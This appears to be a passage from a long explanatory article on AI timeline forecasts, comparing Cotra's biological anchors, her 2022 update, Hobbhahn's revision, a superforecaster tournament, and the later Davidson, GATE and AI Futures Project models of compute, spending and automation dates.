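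The estimate puts such a run about two years ahead of the existing trend. By the same estimate, pooling the country's chips would gain about one year even without much other help. The effort could fail if a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips or a sudden surge in demand raised their price. Developers also need time for experiments before scaling up a thousandfold, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already taken longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

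Cotra's budget does not reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP until about 2035, so a national project would reach that amount seven years earlier. Better algorithms lower the short-horizon anchor's median requirement to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the start of 2028, but that is still eight times what the project could supply. In the rough reconstruction of the forecast, the chance that a transformative run is affordable by then rises only from about 4% to 12% with the project.

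The four companies' spending plans for 2026 are three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed in this scenario, although the money covers more than AI chips. A national project would mainly bring computing power under a single owner. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

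### When does spending growth have to slow?

Spending cannot double or triple every year for long. Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. He told Fortune (2024) that a model would need to be very capable before anyone spent 1% of GDP on training it.

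The leading developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, slightly above the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected. *The Epoch Brief* projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

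Some sources of growth will run out anyway. OpenAI could expand its use of compute seven- to tenfold by taking over everyone else's chips, but after that its compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Developers also need chips to serve paying customers, and *The Epoch Brief* estimates that demand for AI output grows about tenfold a year while the supply grows three- to fourfold. Training runs can also become too long, at which point a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, and says growth in total compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

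Power and chip production probably impose the firmest limits. Epoch AI estimated that a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and that a network of sites could reach 2 × 10³⁰. Cotra's compute budget for 2030 is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so these limits would not have constrained her forecast by then.

In Epoch AI's median projection from 2025, the cluster used for the largest training run costs $200 billion in 2030, and spending then grows by only 20% a year. The researchers first put the cost at about $300 billion, but lowered it when they found that training all the models in the projection would take too much power. In their conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion because AI falls short of expectations. In their aggressive scenario, a cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 because investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

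If a 100-day run costs 7% of the cluster's value, the median projection implies a run costing about $14 billion in 2030. Cotra's equation gives $5.7 billion for that year, but her spending then doubles every two years, while the projection, growing 20% a year, takes nearly four years to double. Her curve overtakes the projection around 2035 and is about three times higher by 2042, when hers reaches the cap. The projected run would not cost 1% of GDP until about 2050, or the mid-2040s if runs lengthen to nine months. As with a lower cap, slower growth would change the cost of a run much more than the date at which it becomes affordable, which would move by only one to two years while hardware and algorithms are still improving. A run that became affordable in 2042 would cost about $120 billion, compared with roughly $400 billion at Cotra's cap.

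## How do the dates move when others supply the numbers?

In 2022, Cotra revised the inputs to her calculation, and the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn and forecasters in a tournament supplied their own. The three sets of inputs give median dates from 2036 to about 2090, a slightly wider span than that between her aggressive and conservative forecasts of 2020.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In 2020 she had given a probability of 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Her revised probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These are her overall judgments, not outputs of the spreadsheet, and she expected them to keep changing.

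Part of the shift comes from how much compute developers can afford. Her corrections to the starting hardware price raise FLOP per dollar about 9.5-fold, or 3.2 doublings. She made this adjustment once and kept the doubling time of 2.5 years. In the worked example with a 2020 requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, the compute budget gains 1.3 doublings a year on the requirement, so arrival comes 2.5 years sooner, in late 2039. The cost falls from $407 billion to about $170 billion because spending has had less time to grow.

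In the rough reconstruction of the whole forecast, the new hardware price raises the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 20% to 29%, raises the probability by 2050 from 55% to 64%, and moves the median about five years earlier. Cotra's probability for 2050 rose by ten points, about as much as the new hardware price alone would add. Her probability for 2036 rose by twenty points, so more than half of that increase must come from her other changes, most of which lower the compute requirement.

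The most important of these was that Cotra lowered her requirements for the first transformative model, though she kept her definition of transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for the model to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering. If the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI systems that made it progress ten times as fast would cut that to one year. A model that automates one field can probably be smaller than one that automates them all.

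A model that writes code for AI research can probably also train on a shorter horizon. Cotra had leaned towards long horizons because she thought a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which might require meta-learning that uses a lot of compute. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that meta-learning was becoming less compute-intensive, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. A coding model can work on tasks close to its training data. Code is plentiful, and most of the thinking behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the reasoning and trial and error behind the experiment.

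She also added a "GPT-N" anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. The short-horizon anchor covered horizons from one second to about 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale. A language model gets feedback about once a second, so the median requirement falls 32-fold, from 10³¹ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. With the other 2020 inputs unchanged, that training run becomes affordable in 2031 for $9 billion, compared with 2035 and $38 billion for the short-horizon anchor. With the new hardware price, it becomes affordable in late 2028 for under $4 billion.

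The lower bar depends on human labour being the main constraint on AI research. One reader of the update disputed this, pointing out that recent records on MATH and MMLU, two difficult tests, had come from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computation. If experiments have to wait for chips, automating the researchers speeds up the experiments by much less than a factor of ten. Another reader doubted that automated search through small changes to existing designs would find anything as valuable as a new learning algorithm. Neither objection affects the hardware correction, but both weaken the case for the lower requirement, and so for the higher probabilities in the 2030s.

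According to Hadshar, Cotra's 2022 update kept her original estimate that algorithmic progress halves compute requirements every 2 to 3.5 years, although a reader asked her about newer evidence for a halving time of about one year. She did expect more investment and AI tools to speed up research, an effect that later models calculate explicitly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts actual progress at 200% a year, against the 30% she had assumed, so she left unchanged the assumption with the largest error. Changing it would have had little effect on her median unless she had also raised the ceilings on improvement.

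She became slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025. Had she cut that input to the $300 million of her conservative forecast, the worked example's date would have been 1.3 years later, offsetting about half of the hardware correction's gain. She put the chance of training a transformative model for less than $10 billion at about 15%. That estimate fits her new dates reasonably well, since her original spending curve passes $10 billion in 2031.

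Readers also questioned the shape of Cotra's new distribution, which implies an almost 4% chance of transformative AI arriving each year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the following decade. Cotra defended some decline, arguing that spending cannot keep rising so quickly. If developers have spent tens of billions of dollars on training runs by the 2040s without producing transformative AI, further increases will be hard to fund. The reader who had raised the point agreed but said nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040, so the curve should be smoother.

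### Did Chinchilla make the date earlier or later?

People drew opposite conclusions from a 2022 DeepMind study. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. By Epoch AI's summary, developers should double the training data each time they double the size of the model. DeepMind then applied this principle to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per parameter.

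Cotra had relied on a 2020 result in which the best amount of data grows more slowly than the network. Her formula therefore gives a brain-sized network only about two examples per parameter when α, the exponent on the parameter count, is 0.8. If each token counts as one example, Chinchilla's ratio raises that to 20 and the requirement grows about ninefold, which almost exactly cancels the hardware correction. Cotra counted Chinchilla's result as a reason for a later date. Her revision should be smaller than ninefold, because her distribution for α already gave substantial probability to values of 1 or more.

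Several readers thought this was backwards. DeepMind had found a way to train good models with less computation, and developers could still use the old one. For example, Nardo (2022) calculates in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that Google could have matched its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM with a 45-billion-parameter one trained on three times as much data, using a quarter of the computation. In Cotra's calculation, a reduction like that is ordinary algorithmic progress and makes the date earlier.

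The two sides disagree because they hold different things fixed. Cotra sets the network's size by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data it needs, so a higher data estimate means more computation. Her critics fix the level of performance and look for the way to reach it with the least computation. They add that the brain may be large for its abilities because it has to learn from so little data. A longer childhood might reduce an animal's evolutionary fitness more than a larger brain would, whereas a developer can double either the data or the network for the same amount of computation. On this view, a network much smaller than the brain could match it if trained on far more examples. But the brain may simply have a better learning algorithm, in which case results from language models would be weak evidence of how large the brain needs to be.

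Nardo reaches both conclusions by choosing different anchors. If total computation grows as before and developers follow Chinchilla, parameter counts grow 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold, so models reach the size of the brain later, while training data grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, so models reach any given amount of data sooner. Cotra's calculation does not extrapolate either quantity by itself, so neither result applies directly to her dates. The amount of data a person receives is also a poor anchor. At 100,000 words a day and two tokens a word, a person receives 3.7 billion tokens of language in fifty years. Chinchilla was trained on nearly 400 times as much and was not transformative.

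The critics have the better argument about the cheapest possible run, because learning a more efficient method cannot raise its cost. Cotra's reading is right only if you trust the brain's size more than any other guide to what a transformative model needs. Her neural-network anchors rest on that assumption, so the later date follows within her model.

Chinchilla also drew attention to the cost of data, which the calculation leaves out. Nardo cites an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens for all publicly available text. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need nearly 2,000 times as much. Once data become expensive, Nardo expects developers to train larger networks on less data than would be best if compute were the only cost. Training would then require more FLOP, and developers would also have to pay for data.

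### Hobbhahn's revision

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) changed as few of Cotra's inputs as he could and got a median of 2036. His table also has an aggressive version and a more cautious one that reflects his personal view.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
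| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model's FLOP per second, relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Weight on short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight on medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
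| Weight on long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

The size of the model matters most. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second as the brain, while Hobbhahn's best guess is about a third as much as the brain. This cuts the model's FLOP per subjective second 32-fold. In Cotra's formula, a model that does less computation per second also has fewer parameters and so needs fewer examples. With α at 0.8, the compute requirement for the neural-network anchors therefore falls by 32^1.8, or about 500-fold, which moves the date seven years earlier in the worked example.

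Changing one input at a time in the rough reconstruction gives similar results. The smaller model moves the median about eight years earlier, and the new weights move it about three years earlier. The faster halving time moves it less than a year earlier, because the old limits on algorithmic progress still apply. The slower hardware trend delays it by two years.

Hobbhahn's main reason for the smaller model is that people learn under constraints that machines don't have. A person sees little data and cannot learn from many experiences in parallel, so the brain may have to be larger than it otherwise would be. He accepts that the brain also has to save energy, so it may already be very efficient. But his argument about data does not justify the full 500-fold reduction. In his argument, a small network makes up for its size by training on more examples, but the formula gives it fewer. With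 the number of examples held fixed, the reduction is only 32-fold and the worked example moves by just under four years.

He gave the genome anchor almost no weight because he saw no plausible way to translate bytes of DNA into parameters. He cut the evolution anchor because modern training methods are far more efficient than evolutionary search and because developers can build in human knowledge. He also thought Cotra had gone too far in ruling out compute requirements close to those of the largest training runs of the time.

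Hobbhahn considered the model overconfident even with his own numbers, because it uses fixed values for hardware and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. In the worked example, with the 2020 requirement fixed at 10³⁴ FLOP, raising the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms by a quarter puts arrival in mid-2038, and lowering them by a quarter puts it in late 2048. Cotra's main forecast leaves out this ten-year spread. Hobbhahn widened his personal distribution by hand to allow for it, and for wars, pandemics and economic crises, which is partly why its median is five years later than his best guess.

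In December 2023 he withdrew his one argument for a later date. He had measured hardware progress at a numerical precision that AI developers no longer used much. When he allowed for lower precision and for the specialised circuits in newer chips, he found faster progress. By then he thought even his aggressive version was too conservative, and his median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier. He was less sure about transformative AI because he had conflicting views on the economic effects.

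### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a far later date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. Three of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for Hadshar to convert the answers and enter them in a copy of her spreadsheet:

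- The largest sum spent on computation for one AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which Hadshar used for 2025. Growth from there to 2050 gave a doubling time of 8.4 years.
- The lowest price of a processor's computing speed on the same three dates. This gave 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the start and a price that halves every 4.1 years.
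- The gain in training efficiency over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030. This gave a halving time of 1.6 years for the compute requirement.

The tournament had no question about the 2020 requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that a transformative run is affordable is 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, and the median is around 2090. Hadshar also combined the most favourable plausible answers to all three questions. All three are unlikely to be so favourable at once, and the resulting median of about 2065 is still later than Cotra's 2052. The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most favourable answers gave a 51% probability by 2050, slightly above Cotra's figure.

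The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI was much less likely than these dates imply. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of it arriving by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey's test was also easier to meet than Cotra's, since it required only a single year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and her definition implies growth of about 32% a year. The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model itself, or at least its distribution for the compute requirement.

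### Why did the tournament inputs give such a late date?

According to Hadshar, slow spending growth accounts for more of the difference from Cotra than any other input from the tournament, and slow hardware progress for most of the rest. In the worked example, if spending doubles every 8.4 years and everything else stays the same, arrival moves from 2042 to 2053. Changing only the rate of hardware progress moves it to 2048. The budget is then still too small when spending reaches its cap in 2042 and algorithms reach their ceiling in late 2044, so the rest of the gap closes slowly. Changing only the starting budget moves arrival to 2046. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress, by itself, brings arrival forward by about a year.

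Using all the tournament inputs together moves arrival to 2076, a much longer delay than the sum of the effects of changing each input separately. Algorithms reach their ceiling in 2035, and after that spending and hardware together add only 0.36 doublings a year. If spending doubled every two years and the other tournament inputs stayed the same, arrival would come in 2050.

The run in 2076 would cost $2.4 billion, less than 1% of its cost in the original example. Spending grows so slowly that developers mostly wait for cheaper hardware. The delay is much smaller when the requirement is low. The median of the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, becomes affordable in 2030 with the tournament inputs, three years later than with Cotra's.

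The two spending forecasts differ mainly in method. Cotra started from what a company could raise if it believed a transformative model was within reach, and worked backwards. Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the cost of recent runs by a modest factor. Some noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. One team argued from the Chinchilla result that spending would be lower, since a shortage of text would keep models small. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to replace higher spending.

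The hardware questions also differed from Cotra's input in using a processor's retail price at release, though large companies pay much less, and in leaving out gains specific to machine learning. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty figures, and that outdated data had led most forecasters to predict future prices higher than those already available.

Hadshar found that by 2023 the most expensive known run had already cost more than the $35 million that the spending forecast predicted for the end of 2024. The forecast for 2050 works out at about $300 million, roughly the low end of what Grok 4 probably cost in 2025. The forecasters finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the data available to them already showed rapid growth. Epoch AI found that training costs had grown about threefold a year up to July 2022, doubling every seven months. Using cloud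 rental prices, Epoch AI later estimated that frontier training costs grew 2.6-fold a year, doubling in less than nine months.

The hardware forecast also missed, with the best available price by 2023 outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than both the tournament's 4.1 years and Cotra's 2.5. This estimate covers a short period, and much of the gain came when buyers moved to a single new generation of chips.

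The superforecasters were most accurate on algorithms, where their halving time of 1.6 years was shorter than Cotra's but still longer than most later measurements. The question covered only image recognition up to 2030, and Hadshar tested slower progress for transformative models by lengthening the halving time to 2.7 years, which hardly changed the results. The tournament's late median therefore depends almost entirely on the two inputs for which the forecasts have been least accurate, so it is weak evidence for a date near 2090.

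The table below compares the inputs and medians, and its last column applies each set of inputs to the worked example. In that column, only the hardware price changes for Cotra's update. For Hobbhahn, the requirement is 500 times lower and halves every 1.45 years, while the spending curve and starting hardware price stay at their original values.

| Source of inputs | Spending in 2025 | Spending doubles every | FLOP per dollar in 2025 | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Requirement halves every | Median | Worked example |
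|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 2 years | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 years | 2–3.5 years | 2052 | 2042, $407 billion |
| Cotra, 2022 | $1 billion, with less confidence | 2 years | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 years | 2–3.5 years | 2040 (her overall judgment) | 2039, $170 billion |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | no listed change | no listed change | no listed change | 2.8 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 2036 | 2032, $15 billion |
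| Tournament superforecasters | $35 million | 8.4 years | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 years | 1.6 years | about 2090 | 2076, $2.4 billion |

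## What happens when spending and progress respond to AI itself?

Cotra's calculation assumes that spending and algorithmic progress follow preset trends until a transformative model becomes affordable. Even a model that could do a tenth of all office work would not change those trends. By 2022, Cotra expected useful AI to attract more money and speed up research before a transformative model became affordable. Later forecasting models calculate these effects, and their median dates are earlier than hers.

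### Davidson's requirement and gap

Tom Davidson published an influential model of this kind in 2023, also for Open Philanthropy. It forecasts when AI could "readily" do every cognitive task that people do for pay. AI could readily do a task if organisations would profit from handing it over and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson defines full automation by what AI can do, whereas Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on growth.

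Davidson took his compute requirement from the biological anchors. His best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP, between the medians of Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. In the interactive version of the model, this figure assumes 2022 algorithms, although Davidson has also described it as the requirement with 2020 algorithms.

The model also needs an estimate of what weaker AI can do. Davidson assumed that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value. This ratio is the effective compute gap. It puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, and a formula in the model's code gives the other levels:

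requirement for a given share of tasks = R ÷ G^(k/7)

R is the requirement for full automation and G is the gap. The exponent k is 0 for full automation, 4 for half of all tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the very first tasks. Davidson's best guesses give these requirements:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The first tasks | 10³⁰ |
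| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

The size of the gap is very uncertain, but a comparison with chimpanzees suggests it is small. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Under the Chinchilla result, a network three times as large should be trained on three times as much data, which takes only about ten times the compute. If chimpanzees could do less than 20% of human work, a tenfold increase in compute might be enough to go from 20% to all of it.

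But AI is much better at some tasks than others, which suggests a larger gap. Extrapolating from the GPT models implies that some language tests need about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and tasks across the whole economy probably vary more than language tests do. Machines may also have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked on farms, without coming close to doing the rest.

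### Faster spending and faster research

Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it can do 6% of cognitive tasks, which his best guess put at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Spending on training runs, algorithms and chip research then grows faster. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Spending had room to grow a lot, since the world then spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Developers could also use a larger share of the world's existing chips for training, which is quicker than building factories for new ones.

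Extra research money brings diminishing returns in some fields, and Davidson used a type of economic growth model that allows for this. For algorithms, he assumed that each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If the inputs grow 2.4-fold in a year, for example, efficiency grows by a factor of

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Progress therefore speeds up or slows down with the growth of the research effort.

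AI adds to that effort as it automates research tasks. If AI takes over a fifth of them, human researchers can move to the remaining four-fifths, where each task gets 25% more of their time. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but this helps less and less because the other tasks become bottlenecks. At Davidson's setting for how well tasks can substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour on a share f of equally important tasks could speed up research by at most

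(1 ÷ (1 − f))³

if equipment is not a constraint. That is about twofold when f is 20% and 4.6-fold when it is 40%. Davidson's own estimates were lower, at about 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might do as much as 40% of it by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

His best guesses give 20% automation around 2036 and full automation in 2040. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortens the time between the two by a factor of about 2.5. In the earlier worked example, which uses steady trends, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP was not affordable until 2055. The 15-year difference is not all due to feedback, because the two calculations also use different starting values and limits.

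Davidson was much less certain about the transition than the single dates suggest. Assuming full automation arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that it would come within a year of 20% automation, 50% within three years and 80% within ten. With a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, those probabilities would rise to 40%, 70% and 90%. A lower requirement makes a fast transition more likely because AI becomes useful while developers can still scale up quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

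### Objections to the model

Davidson's model assumes that spending will rise and leaves out firms' profit motives, an omission he acknowledged was a significant weakness. AI companies might create a great deal of value but capture little of it, for instance because competition keeps prices low. In his example, developers cannot raise much more than $5 billion for a training run even after many investors have recognised AI's potential.

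Companies have since committed huge sums to computing, which makes that case less likely. But no known training run has cost close to $5 billion, so the objection still applies to what a developer would spend on a single run.

A critic who examined the code also objected that, under the formula for partial automation, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. Suppose the requirement for full automation rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP while the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10³². The gap between them grows from a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁷, and the formula cuts the requirement for 6% automation to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a tenth of its earlier value. Investors therefore wake up about 2.5 years sooner, even though the only change was to the difficulty of tasks that AI will automate much later.

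The critic rewrote the formula so that the easiest tasks no longer depended on the gap. In this example, the wake-up date then stayed the same, and the time from 20% to full automation rose from 8.6 years to 11. In a second example, a clever technique makes full automation possible as soon as AI can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's formula then brings full automation forward by a little over a year, while the revised formula brings it forward by 3.4 years. A choice made partly for mathematical convenience can therefore move the date by about as much as a tenfold change in the requirement did in the early rows of the worked example.

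Davidson also assumed that workers move immediately to tasks AI cannot do, and that automating every task that existed in 2022 means automating everything. He suggested including any new kinds of work in the requirement. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when full automation arrives, because that date affects which tasks will exist. The model also leaves out the cost of data, which could delay automation of the hardest tasks even when developers have enough compute.

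A commenter doubted that there was enough evidence for such growth models to support a forecast. Davidson's best reply was that the alternative, extending past trends, would underestimate progress if research spending grows faster than it used to. His model matches those trends when spending grows at its usual rate and predicts faster progress when spending growth speeds up. This is a good reason to include feedback, but it doesn't show that the model gets the size of the feedback right.

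### Investment as an economic decision

Davidson mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investors decide how much to spend based on future returns. Epoch AI released its GATE model in 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE sets its compute requirement with the biological-anchors method and, like Davidson's model, lets AI gradually take over research tasks.

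In GATE, a simulated economy chooses how much of its output to consume now and how much to invest in chips and research, and it invests more when it expects the resulting automation to be worth more. Investors with this foresight have no reason to wait until AI can do 6% of tasks. Spending also depends on the compute requirement, because a distant or uncertain payoff justifies less investment today. In Cotra's model, by contrast, developers spend the same amount in 2035 whether a transformative model needs 10³⁰ FLOP or 10⁴⁰.

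With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. GATE accounts for profit, which Davidson was criticized for leaving out, but it instead assumes that investors correctly foresee how valuable AI will be. If investors are too cautious, spending will rise later than the model predicts.

### A rerun with newer trends

Davidson's original settings implied that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later measured annual growth of four- to fivefold in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, which together imply about 12-fold growth in effective compute. In early 2025, a rerun of Davidson's model with these trends moved the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

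The rerun also lowered the compute requirement. It put the effective compute of the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, at about 10²⁷ FLOP and used a guess that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 200,000 times as much. The new requirement is therefore 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. This change alone moves full automation to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028.

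The next table compares these dates with an extrapolation in which compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024 and grows at a constant rate, without feedback from AI.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Initial growth in effective compute | Davidson's model | Simple extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2047 |
| 10³⁶ | 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10³² | 2.5-fold a year | 2032 | 2038 |
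| 2 × 10³² | 12-fold a year | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |

With slow growth, the model gives dates six or seven years earlier than the extrapolation. With fast growth and the lower requirement, the difference is only about a year, because AI reaches full automation before it has much time to speed up research. In the second row, the model's date is later than the extrapolation's, probably because the model limits the share of the world's chips that developers can use for training, which slows growth. The rerun's date is therefore earlier mostly because of faster trends and a lower requirement, rather than the feedback that Davidson added.

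The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is mostly a guess, and the rerun's author thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. One piece of evidence came from AI research engineering tests run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts did in four hours. With more time, people improved much more than the models did, so the result is weak evidence about projects that take months.

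The new requirement depends on the gap between the tasks AI can do now and the hardest ones, rather than on the brain. Nobody has measured that gap either. At 12-fold growth a year, a gap 100 times larger delays the date by just under two years.

### Scenarios and their costs

The rerun's author also calculated three scenarios in a spreadsheet. These leave out most of the feedback in Davidson's model until shortly before full automation, when AI contributes most to research.

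| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that 2024 models can automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap between 1% and full automation, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Serious slowdown |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2028 | 2035–2036 |

Growth slows because of limits on what developers can pay. At the growth rates of the time, the data centres for training and serving the best models would cost close to $1 trillion soon after 2030, and spending that much seemed unlikely unless full automation was clearly near. In the central scenario, growth in training compute falls from about fourfold a year to threefold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2030. Algorithmic progress slows half as much, in case the supply of researchers also grows more slowly.

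Davidson assumes the opposite, that spending accelerates when AI becomes useful. The slowdown hardly affects the central date, because most of it comes after full automation. It matters more in the conservative scenario, where the data centres behind the best models of 2035 cost only about $15 billion.

In the central scenario, AI systems automate half of AI research by the end of 2027, after training in data centres that cost about $10 billion each. Better algorithms then allow full automation on a similar amount of hardware. A 100-day run would use up less than $700 million of such a data centre's value, whereas the run in the worked example costs $407 billion. The author later accepted that the data centres would probably cost more. Even so, a much lower compute requirement and faster algorithms make the final run cheap enough that Cotra's spending cap has no effect.

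### Measuring tasks instead of brains

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. The group built a model that also keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. Its researchers argue that by 2025, trends in what AI could do had become better evidence about the compute requirement than biology was.

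The forecasters start from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. They relate time horizons to effective compute, extend the trend, and choose the horizon at which AI could do all of a developer's coding. The effective compute at that horizon is the requirement. Their forecasting model then simulates how soon a leading developer could reach it, allowing for changes in computing power, the number of human researchers and the help AI gives them.

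The model divides AI research into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The coder lets researchers run experiments faster, but people still have to choose which experiments are worth running. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes these choices as well as the best people and can replace all human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of what is possible.

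The last stage need not be fast. Better AI chooses better experiments, but new ideas become harder to find and computing power for experiments remains limited. In some of the simulations, AI advances from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows until developers build more computing capacity.

In most simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress. Developing that software takes computing power for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Cotra's budget covers only the final training run, so it leaves out much of the cost of this progress.

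Adding detail sometimes made the dates later. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, mainly because partial automation sped up research less in the new model. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages, and gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

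### How much do task lengths say?

It is hard to know what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any particular horizon would be enough. Forecasters also dispute the shape of the trend. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, so the trend should curve upwards. Forecasters who disagree about when that happens can reach very different dates from the same measurements.

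In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update shortened the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. It also reduced the required horizon from three years to one, based on a new judgment about what coding requires. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date about six or seven months closer at the new rate.

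By August, the group had added two other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is

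5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

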